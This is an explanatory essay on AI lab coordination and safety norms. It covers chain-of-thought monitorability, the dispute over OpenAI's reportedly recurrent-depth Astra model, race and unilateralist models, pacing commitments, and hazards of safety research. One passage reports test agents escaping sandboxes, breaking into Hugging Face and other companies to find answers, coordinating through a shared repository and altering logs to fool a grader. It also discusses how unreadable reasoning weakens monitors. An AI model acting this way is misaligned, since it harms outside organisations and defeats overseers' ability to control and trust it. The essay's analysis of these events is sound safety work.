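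Korbak and colleagues had good reasons for asking so little. Nobody knew how much readability was enough, or which kinds of training damaged it most. They also worried that a firm promise to protect the notes could rule out better safety methods, such as training that corrects the reasoning itself. The mild wording probably made it easier for employees of rival companies to sign the paper. But a developer could adopt an unreadable design, explain the decision in a paragraph and still have followed the paper's recommendation. He Jiankui had similarly treated a report's list of strict conditions as support for editing embryos.

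Many people came to treat the paper as closer to a prohibition. *Astra is hard to monitor* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes it as researchers at the top labs signing a statement against doing things like this. The unwritten norm that safety researchers later defended was therefore stricter than the text the labs' staff had signed.

### The record before Astra

OpenAI had a related rule before the paper appeared. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, says that the company hid the chain of thought from users of o1-preview, an early reasoning model, mainly to avoid pressure to make it presentable. A secondary reason was to stop competitors from training their own models on it. Since then, Pachocki says, OpenAI has tried not to reward or penalise the reasoning itself.

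OpenAI also did some of what the paper asked. Tomek Korbak, one of the paper's two lead authors, moved to OpenAI and repeated the request to developers in a November 2025 talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*. The next month, OpenAI published a set of tests in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). In a later article, published before Astra, it described its models' reasoning as generally easy to monitor and warned that this might not last.

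According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic disclosed in a risk report that it had unintentionally put training pressure on its models' chains of thought. The disclosure is evidence that Anthropic takes the norm seriously, since a company that didn't care about it could have kept quiet. But the accident also suggests that good intentions aren't enough. Pachocki says the norm is getting harder to follow, partly because models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, messages to other AIs and tool use. Developers have to supervise much of that activity, so they can no longer cleanly separate it from the reasoning that is meant to stay private.

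As far as outsiders could tell, two of the leading labs largely kept to the norm for about a year. They had little reason to break it, because no frontier lab was known to have a hidden form of reasoning worth using.

### The Astra dispute

On 1 September 2026 the technology news site The Information, citing an unnamed person with knowledge of the work, reported that OpenAI had built its next model, GPT-6 Astra, with recurrent depth. The design has clear commercial appeal. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future...*, says that in some studies such looped models matched ordinary ones with 50 to 90 per cent less computing, at a time when business customers were complaining about their AI bills.

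Greenblatt wrote that if the report was right, it might be "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said the company seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines.

Pachocki replied within hours. He said he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting", and said in Astra's defence that its depth was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". GPT-4 dates from 2023 and could solve only a small part of a problem in a single step. If Astra can do at most twice as much in a step, it still has to write down much of its reasoning. As Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* points out, Pachocki did not deny that OpenAI had used recurrent depth.

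The figure reassured some critics. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called it great news and asked companies to go no further until they had much better tools for understanding models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was not too worried about a model with twice GPT-4's effective layers, but feared it could lead to models with many more loops. Hashim reports that other critics thought the amount didn't matter. They believed no company should weaken monitoring at all to improve performance, because the taboo's value depends on nobody breaking it.

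People on both sides had co-written the same paper. Its authors included Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project and told Pachocki that others might go further even if OpenAI did not. Korbak, the lead author, was now defending Astra. He wrote that the day a frontier lab trained a large recurrent or otherwise unmonitorable model would be among the darkest in the current era of AI, but that it had not come. He and some of his co-authors agreed that the design was dangerous but disagreed about whether OpenAI had just used it.

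OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It published test results, as the 2025 paper had recommended. The card's training section describes the data and method in general terms and does not name the architecture. OpenAI could say that no explanation was required, because the paper recommended one only when a new architecture made reasoning impossible to monitor, and Astra's reasoning could still be monitored.

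### Are loops any worse than layers?

Pachocki's defence depends on the idea that looping layers has much the same effect as adding layers. Astral Codex Ten explains this with a four-layer model. Normally the data pass through layers 1, 2, 3 and 4, for a depth of four. If the model instead runs layers 2 and 3 three times, the path becomes 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4, and the depth is eight. Someone reading the notes would be in much the same position with a model of eight ordinary layers.

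Suppose a problem takes 40 steps, each using one layer, and the model writes one note whenever it reaches the top layer with steps remaining. The looped model, which runs through its middle pair of layers *k* times, has a depth of 2*k* + 2.

| Design (illustrative) | Layers built | Depth | Notes written during a 40-step problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four ordinary layers | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| Four layers, middle pair run 3 times | 4 | 8 | 4 |
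| Eight ordinary layers | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Four layers, middle pair run 19 times | 4 | 40 | 0 |

The two designs with a depth of eight leave the same number of notes, so it would be odd to forbid one and allow the other. Developers have been adding layers for years, from 48 in GPT-2 to 96 in GPT-3, without anyone calling it a breach. Raschka, who writes about how language models work, makes the similar point that moving to a larger model also shifts computation out of the text.

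Critics worry about the difference in the last row. To reach a depth of 40, a developer using ordinary layers has to build and train 36 more of them, while a developer with a looped model only has to change the number of loops. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, warned that OpenAI would be able to increase the recurrence massively and destroy the value of the chain of thought.

However, loops have limits. Each one takes computing time, so on a fixed budget, a model that loops more has less computing time left for writing. Reusing a layer also doesn't give the model more room to store knowledge, as adding a new layer would. Astral Codex Ten adds that models learned to reason in words by training on human writing, and that nobody can yet train one to reason in loops for as long as a problem requires. If that remains true, developers may stop at a few loops for practical reasons alone.

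This makes it hard to credit the norm with OpenAI's restraint. The company says it kept the depth low so that the reasoning would stay legible, and the speed of Pachocki's reply suggests the criticism mattered to him. But a company with no interest in monitoring might have chosen a similar number of loops because it gave the best performance for the money. A better test will come if many loops turn out to be profitable. *On keeping chains of thought monitorable* reports some technical safety researchers' guesses about how much efficiency unreadable reasoning would offer by the time of AGI. The median guess was a tenfold gain, which few companies would voluntarily give up for safety.

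### A line that nobody had drawn

A norm works through blame, and people can blame a developer effectively only if they agree on what counts as a breach. Nobody had settled whether the limit was any recurrence at all, a number of loops, a total depth, or a score on a readability test. OpenAI broke the norm by the strictest of these standards but may not have come close to breaking it by others.

OpenAI says in the system card that it will not accept further losses of monitoring beyond a certain point without new ways of showing that its models are well behaved, but it does not say where that point is. A developer that sets an unpublished limit can move it later, perhaps without noticing. If each new model is only a little deeper than the last, its makers can truthfully say each time that the change is small.

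Outsiders also had no good way to check. In early September they had an anonymous leak and one number from the company's chief scientist, which was relative to GPT-4's layer count, a figure OpenAI has never published. The UK AI Security Institute did test Astra, but had limited time and could not finish its work on the model as an agent. The policy writer Dean Ball complained that people were settling intricate technical questions on social media with almost no facts, and compared it to arguing about a company's finances without audited accounts. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, agreed that independent assessment was desperately needed, and replied that people would keep shouting on social media until it existed.

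The outcry did get OpenAI to explain itself, which the 2025 paper could not compel it to do. But it also worried several OpenAI researchers, because rivals might wrongly conclude that the company had abandoned readable reasoning and then abandon it too. Mynet's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zekâ tekniği endişe yarattı*, a Turkish report drawing on The Information, says that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also discussed the technique. If nobody can verify that developers are following a norm, a false report of a breach may therefore cause it to collapse, as a real breach may.

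### Reasoning becomes harder to read anyway

Even if every developer had obeyed a ban on loops, Astra's reasoning might still have been less readable than its predecessor's. Recent models have become harder to oversee, which Pachocki attributes to other causes. He says that the boundary around the notes has blurred, that models are getting better at controlling their own reasoning, and that stronger basic training lets them do more without writing anything. On his account, a lab can lose readability just by making its next model larger and better.

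Mowshowitz doubts that this is the whole explanation. The decline was larger than people would have expected from earlier models, nobody seems to have predicted it, and at least one change in architecture came at the same time. He also points out that OpenAI's explanation would be the more alarming one if it were true, because a lab can remove a design feature that causes trouble but can hardly be expected to remove the improvements it set out to make. Outsiders cannot tell how much each cause contributed, so they cannot say how much of the loss is anyone's fault.

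Some people at OpenAI have concluded that the norm protects the wrong thing. Joshua Achiam argued that the chain of thought was always too fragile to be a long-term safeguard, and that coordinating everyone around it was unwise. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation answered that a useful tool's eventual failure is no reason to break it early, when nothing can replace it. Shavit has the stronger argument for the next few years. Achiam's objection still matters, because a lab that expects readable reasoning to disappear soon has less reason to make sacrifices for it.

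### From a norm to a rule

Governments and the labs have since begun to discuss firmer measures. On 9 September, US senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asking what the company had done to find out whether recurrent depth would affect oversight of its agents. He gave OpenAI until 24 September to answer and called for mandatory independent audits. According to *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026), the EU's code of practice turns the 2025 paper's request for reporting into a filing to the EU's AI Office. Reporting a decline is still a much lighter duty than preventing one.

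Pachocki now wants governments or outside auditors to enforce minimum safety standards, and his essay was one of several calls for a slowdown that September. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers. The talks began before most of that month's alarm, and Scripps News' *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* traces them to a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, who wanted such a body to test advanced models before release. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised President Trump against the idea. Pachocki said that OpenAI was discussing concrete standards with outside organisations and would have more to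 share "in the next months".

Any standard will have to specify what developers must not do. Before Astra's launch, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic proposed in *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* that models be judged by results. Labs would test whether a model could commit serious sabotage undetected by its monitor, and would not use a model that could, even internally. They could choose any architecture and any monitoring method that passed. People who trust chains of thought and people who expect better tools to replace them could both accept this rule. It would also cover models whose reasoning became less readable through ordinary scaling.

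One reply in the same discussion favoured a rule about architecture as well, for reasons that apply closely to Astra. A lab can run Hubinger's test only on a model that it has already trained. By then many people have worked hard on the model and want to release it, and starting again would be enormously expensive. If it failed, they would argue about whether the test was fair and probably settle for a partial fix. The tests also cover only misbehaviour that someone has thought of, whereas a readable chain of thought can reveal things that nobody was looking for. A new architecture might also do its damage over several generations of models, so clear evidence would emerge only after the lab had come to depend on it.

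Another participant thought it better to wait, because it is easier to get a design withdrawn once there is evidence of harm than on suspicion alone. The history of tools and agents gives some support to acting early, because warnings did little to stop agents once they were selling well. But an early rule has to specify exactly what it forbids. One suggestion was to ban architectures whose hidden reasoning has no fixed limit, since that property has a precise mathematical definition. Astra, whose depth is at most twice GPT-4's, would presumably be allowed.

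## What happens if one developer refuses?

Critics of Astra worried partly that other labs might copy it and go further. Even if most developers follow a norm, a single holdout can still build the dangerous system, so it matters how likely a holdout is.

Suppose ten developers could each build a risky design, and a campaigner has a 90 per cent chance of talking each one out of it. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten agree is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, so the chance that at least one refuses is about 65 per cent. With three developers, it is about 27 per cent. To reduce it to 10 per cent with ten developers, the campaigner would need about a 99 per cent chance of persuading each one. No persuasion effort on record, including Vael Gates's interviews, has come close to that success rate.

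Developers read the same news and watch each other, so their decisions aren't independent. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that events favour the campaigner, perhaps because of a frightening accident. Each developer agrees with probability 98 per cent if events are favourable and 58 per cent if they aren't. Each still agrees 90 per cent of the time overall, but the chance of at least one holdout among the ten is about 35 per cent, compared with 65 per cent if they decided independently. If all ten always made the same choice, the chance would be 10 per cent.

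This is good news only if one developer refusing is as bad as ten refusing. If safety needs only a majority to cooperate, independent developers fall short about 1 time in 600, whereas developers who always move together fall short 1 time in 10.

Competition can also make developers more likely to choose differently from one another, because each gains more by refusing when more of its rivals agree. In the extreme case, exactly one of ten developers refuses, and it is equally likely to be any of them. The campaigner then has a 90 per cent chance of persuading any given developer, but never persuades all ten.

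### Holdouts with good intentions

A developer that refuses may sincerely want to help. In *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider groups in which any member can take a step that affects everyone. All the members want the common good, but their estimates of whether the step would help are imperfect. The most optimistic member effectively decides for the whole group. If each of *N* members independently has a probability *p* of mistaking a harmful step for a good one, the probability that somebody takes it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. With ten members and a 5 per cent chance of error each, that is about 40 per cent.

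In the paper's example, the step has a true value of −1, and people's errors in estimating that value follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One person acting alone would go ahead about 16 per cent of the time, but with four people, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50 per cent. As a group grows, its average estimate tends to get more accurate, but its highest estimate tends to get less accurate. Auctions have the same problem, known as the winner's curse, because the bidder who most overrates an item tends to win it.

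Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, who brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859, which many other people could have done but hadn't. They also discuss Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who later left the Manhattan Project. In 1939 he realised that fission might allow an enormously powerful explosion and resolved to tell nobody. When war broke out, he decided that the Germans were probably working on a bomb and told colleagues. Bostrom and colleagues say this set off Britain's bomb project, though they don't claim to know whether he was wrong.

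A similar problem arises when a plan needs everyone's agreement, because the member most pessimistic about it can then spoil it. Vetoes in the UN Security Council work this way, and so did Joliot-Curie's refusal to join the 1939 secrecy pact. A single lab could likewise block an AI slowdown that required every lab's consent.

"The Unilateralist's Curse" proposes a "principle of conformity": when each member of a group can act alone, each should become less willing to do so, by enough that the group as a whole no longer acts too often. They can share information and talk until they agree, or each can assume that they are the most optimistic member and demand stronger evidence. In one version of the model, someone who is the only person able to act should go ahead whenever they estimate the action's value to be above zero, but the threshold rises to 0.54 with two people and to 1 with four.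 Members can also keep their own opinions and let the group decide, by obeying an existing law, holding a vote, or imagining how a vote would go. The biologists who paused recombinant DNA research in 1974 did something like this when they waited for the Asilomar conference.

The obvious objection is that much progress came from people who ignored their peers. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going, though most others with access to them would presumably have voted against leaking them. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply to the paper by Bostrom and colleagues, emphasizes their admission that the principle might not have improved history. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successful mavericks and forget the others, and that past scholars may have been so deferential that a bias towards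 acting alone did some good by offsetting their deference.

That second answer suggests treating builders and whistleblowers differently. Investors and customers reward a lab for being first, so little holds it back from building a stronger model. An employee who wants to warn the public, however, risks losing their salary and friendships. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic was also a unilateral act, and a rule that made such warnings rarer could easily do more harm than good.

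*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that the unilateralist's curse doesn't affect every group of agents, because someone who understands the situation can allow for it. A sensible bidder at an auction does the same by bidding less than they think the item is worth. Bostrom and colleagues accept this in theory but doubt that real people can do the calculation.

Voting has a more awkward problem for AI. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote among those able to act leaves out anyone who thought the project was a bad idea and so never acquired the ability. A vote among frontier labs would exclude everyone who chose not to start one.

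### Races in which everyone knows the danger

Developers also have selfish reasons to refuse. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

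A success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster.

The simplest case is one where no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All of them choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning in place of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. In return it accepts an extra risk of disaster of ε whenever it wins, which costs ε/*n* on average. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, at

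*s* = µ / (*en*), or at *s* = 1 if that fraction comes to more than 1.

So safety falls when there are more teams or when teams dislike each other more, and it rises with µ, the importance of skill relative to corner-cutting. The table applies the paper's formulas to the case µ = 2.

| Chance of disaster (µ = 2) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
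|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Making capabilities public can raise the risk, because a leader who sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay in front. But sometimes it lowers the risk. With two teams, enmity 0.5 and µ = 1, the risk is 56 per cent when each team knows only its own capability and 42 per cent when all capabilities are public. Adding teams can also lower the risk if capabilities are private and skill counts for a lot, because only weak teams then cut safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

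Every team in this model knows the odds of disaster and cuts safety anyway, so a campaign that only informed developers of the risk would change nothing. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging teams, since these reduce enmity or the number of competitors.

The result about information depends heavily on assuming that the slightest lead wins the race. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager relax this assumption in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They find that when capabilities are public, teams compete less if they discover they are far apart and harder if they discover they are close. On balance, openness makes the race more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely, and safer otherwise. They also find that a race gets more dangerous as the loser's carelessness matters more, which is a realistic worry for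 AI because a lab in third place can also have a serious accident.

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, examine when outside pressure is needed. If skipping precautions makes a team 1.5 times as fast and the final prize is large, private and shared interests conflict when the chance of disaster is between about 33 and 78 per cent. When the chance is higher, teams are careful for their own sake, and when it is lower, the extra speed is worth the risk for everybody in the model. This last result is hard to accept for AI, and it follows from assuming that careless teams lose their own winnings in a disaster but no bystanders are harmed.

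In the range where interests conflict, careful teams can help by slowing down careless ones, such as by reporting them or refusing to share research. If they can stop a careless team completely, safe development prevails throughout that range. But penalties can also hold back useful work, a drawback Han and colleagues did not find with rewards for careful teams.

### Could the problem be one of trust?

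Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, are more hopeful in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They believe many AI companies would like to take less risk but fear falling behind, and might behave responsibly if they expected others to do the same. They also doubt that being first is always an advantage, since a later entrant can learn from the leader's research and mistakes.

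In a simple example, two labs each get 4 points if both are careful and 1 if both are careless. If only one is careful, it gets 0, and the best choice for each lab depends on what the careless one gets. If the careless lab gets 5, the two are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by being careless whatever the other does, so assurances are useless. If the careless lab gets 3, a lab does better by being careful as long as it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to be careful too. The labs' problem is then mutual suspicion, which good evidence about each other's conduct could solve.

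Askell and colleagues list five factors that make cooperation more likely, each matching a part of this example. Trust raises each lab's confidence that the other will be careful, possibly above the 50 per cent it needs. The other four are a larger shared gain from care (the 4), a smaller loss for a betrayed lab (the 0), a smaller gain from betrayal (the 5 or the 3), and a larger shared loss when everyone is careless (the 1). Askell and colleagues suggest that labs correct false beliefs about AI development, work together on research, open themselves to oversight and reward good conduct. Advocates can influence all of these without changing anyone's mind about extinction.

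Labs have also made promises that depend on what others do. Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on which safeguards dangerous models need, has allowed OpenAI to loosen its own requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

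The clause is easy to defend for a single company, because its restraint prevents less harm once a dangerous system is already on the market. But if several labs adopted the same policy, one developer's careless release could loosen safeguards at all of them. A promise to match others might still deter that release if the careless developer would lose something when the others followed. Han and colleagues found that a strategy of starting out safe and then copying the other player's last move did not make safe outcomes more common.

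### The Hugging Face incident

An incident in the summer of 2026 frightened the labs, and a shared fright of this kind might lead them to make similar decisions. OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures how well AI can exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to stay inside closed environments. According to OpenAI's account in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they used a previously unknown flaw to reach a machine with internet access, concluded that Hugging Face might host the answers, and broke into it. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* adds that the agents had coordinated through a software repository that their environments shared, and afterwards altered the record of their activity to trick the automated grader.

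Hugging Face detected the intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Similar cases at other developers soon became public. Anthropic searched 141,000 test runs and found that its models had broken into three organisations. Meta disclosed a case in August. In September, Google admitted that its models had broken into three companies in May.

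The damage was small, but none of these companies had rejected safety work, so a count of developers who refuse it would have missed all of them. Several were testing for dangerous abilities when their models escaped. A developer can have this kind of accident even if it agrees to every precaution anyone has asked for.

Sam Altman said the breach was the first he had felt "viscerally" and that it forced OpenAI to pause training (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). OpenAI released Astra about six weeks after the announcement.

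### The calls to slow down

In late July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote in a public letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research, but left open whether anyone should use them.

The signatories, who included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, disagreed about what should come next. The Decoder reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked reaction. John Schulman of Thinking Machines hoped the labs would design something voluntarily before the government stepped in.

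On 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, said he had changed his mind about slowing down. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Since then, AI had begun to speed up AI research. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents like OpenAI's but more capable could take over the internet. He proposed three steps:

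- Outside evaluators would work inside each frontier lab with roughly an employee's access. Anthropic committed to this straight away.
- Labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help.
- Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

The heads of rival labs endorsed the essay within nine hours. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Elon Musk did so after an hour, Altman at lunchtime and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind in the evening. Altman also said OpenAI would admit evaluators. If the labs' problem was mutual suspicion, this was close to what Askell and colleagues would have recommended.

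Agreeing in public is easy, though. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk soon added that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could keep new capabilities from the public. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He said that if they didn't, everyone would know they wanted rules that suited them.

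Ten days before the essay, the former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler told Fortune (2026) that the labs' temporary slowdowns were a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing". The evaluators are meant to verify the pacing. Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the labs have given them slightly less access than an employee has, partly to protect trade secrets. The American Conservative complains that Anthropic is paying one of its evaluators, the consultancy Accenture, $1 billion over five years. A rival deciding whether to trust Anthropic's slowdown might reasonably worry about both the limited access and the payment.

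### Agreements that may be illegal or incomplete

American competition law makes it risky for rivals to agree to limit what they produce, even for good reasons, so Amodei wanted the government to grant a waiver. Altman replied that safety work did not have to wait for one. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a few commercially aligned companies should not write the rules behind such a waiver, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*.

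On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that support for a slowdown by the companies' leaders was an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported that month. Whatever the merits of the case, the threat of such suits encourages labs to decide separately, and in the race models, labs that decide separately end up cutting safety.

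The government offered a looser arrangement. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed an accord that calls for internal controls, a team to check them, outside auditors and board oversight. The accord creates no new legal requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, and Trump called it morally binding. Its published terms do not limit the pace of development. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

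China is the holdout that Amodei worries about most. He wrote that Chinese projects will pull ahead if American companies slow down by more than their lead. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's plan an attempt to curb China's AI development.

The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* compares the essay with a two-player race model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one of the model's four outcomes, the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to catch up. The sprint ends when the laggard comes to see a catastrophe as worse, not because it has fewer chips. If this is right, persuading Chinese developers matters more than Amodei's emphasis on export controls suggests.

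The article also compares pacing with the nuclear test ban of 1963, which left out underground tests because other countries could not detect them from a distance. A data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where an AI is answering users' questions. Governments would therefore need inspectors, or some new way to measure what the chips are doing.

### Did persuaded leaders build anything differently?

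OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September after its researchers raised safety concerns, and put off its stock market listing. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he called the delay substantial because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. He said no particular incident had prompted it. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent that day, so investors do not seem to have thought the delay would do the company much harm.

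Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. It calls this an experiment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation that would include a longer wait, of perhaps 60 to 90 days, though he thought a complete pause was neither feasible nor desirable.

*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimates of what these measures achieve. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same project's model to estimate the effect on when superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, arrives.

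| Measure | Lifland's median estimate | Gould and Bostock's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2–3 days later | Not estimated |
| 14-day wait for every new frontier model | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later | Superintelligence arrives 37 days later |
| 60-day wait (60–90 days in Lifland's case) | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 months later | Superintelligence arrives 126 days later |

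The training delay achieves so little because Anthropic's other research continues. The waiting periods have a larger effect, but researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. Lifland stresses that the estimates are very uncertain and thinks the 2–3 day figure is a little too low. The AI Futures Project also wants a much stronger slowdown, so it has no reason to make Amodei's version look good. Still, all these figures fall well short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei had hoped for in September.

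Six weeks spent fixing security could prevent an accident even if the next model arrived almost on schedule, and a short wait lets a lab practise for a longer one. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was still unimpressed. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour while driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog, and after reading about the 14 days he changed the 50 to 85.

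Persuasion visibly affected when the labs trained and released models and who could watch them, but it had much less effect on what they built. The leaders who endorsed pacing did not promise to give up agents, and Amodei said that pacing did not mean halting technical progress. The 14-day wait comes closest to giving up a risky way of building AI, since it briefly keeps each new model from helping to make its successor. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping with the research.

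## Can safety research make dangerous AI easier to build?

Much safety research is about how models work and how to make them do what people want. That knowledge can also help someone who only wants a stronger model, or who wants to remove a model's safeguards.

### Data, ideas and attention

Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) describes many types of harm that true information can do, and three matter most here. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which can be dangerous even without the details. An attention hazard comes from pointing out potent ideas or details, even if they are already public.

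In 1939, the possibility of using fission in a bomb was an idea hazard. Fermi's 1940 figure for graphite was a possible data hazard. Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda, described an attention hazard in a 1999 memo. He wrote that he and his associates had noticed chemical and biological weapons only because their enemies kept saying how easy the weapons were to make.

These hazards call for different precautions. A researcher can avoid a data hazard by publishing a finding without the code, but that does little if the idea itself is dangerous. Even a speech that contains nothing new can create an attention hazard. Early warnings about AI may have done so, since they seem to have encouraged some people to found labs.

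### Training on human feedback

People have argued most about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It began as an attempt to solve an old safety problem, which is that people find it hard to write down exactly what they want. In 2017 Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, and colleagues there and at DeepMind showed people pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and asked which they preferred. A model learned to predict these choices, and the robot learned to act in ways the model scored highly. After about 900 comparisons, the robot could do a backflip, which is very hard to specify in code.

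The method also made language models much more useful. In 2022 OpenAI found that raters preferred the answers of an RLHF model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained in a similar way, that November.

Christiano defended research on RLHF in a January 2023 post on the forum LessWrong. He thought the method mattered little to profits then, because a lab could get most of the benefit by training a model to imitate good answers, and that labs would have adopted it anyway as it became more valuable. He also expected safety researchers' accidental contribution to capabilities to be small, since they were a small part of the field and weren't trying to speed it up. Holding RLHF back, he argued, might only have hidden how capable models already were and made progress more abrupt once people found out. He also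 thought researchers would have struggled to work on harder alignment problems without first trying the basic solution.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, was puzzled that Christiano could say this so soon after ChatGPT's release, since Habryka saw RLHF as nearly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. Christiano replied that the conversational format and easy public access mattered more. He said RLHF models were only modestly better than models that had learned by imitation.

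Later events support parts of both arguments. In January 2025 DeepSeek reported that it had trained a model by rewarding correct answers, without human preferences, and had raised its score on a mathematics competition from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent. Labs could therefore get large gains from reinforcement learning without human feedback, which fits Christiano's view that they would have made such gains anyway. But they drew on practical experience of running reinforcement learning on large language models, much of which came from RLHF.

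RLHF has also been a mixed success as a safety method. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o that flattered users, and partly blamed rewards based on users' thumbs-up ratings. A fair guess is that RLHF research brought forward the release of a popular chatbot by months rather than years, but nobody can test what would have happened in 2022 without it.

### Interpretability

Interpretability researchers look inside a neural network to work out how it produces its answers. In April 2023, safety researchers Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan asked in an online post whether the field should publish its findings. Publication attracts new people to the field and lets others catch mistakes, but someone who understands why a network works may also see how to build a better one. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute had made most of its new research private by default in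 2018 out of a similar worry. Hobbhahn and Chan found no general answer. They suggested that researchers first show a finding to a few trusted people if it has a high potential to advance AI capabilities, and publish other findings widely.

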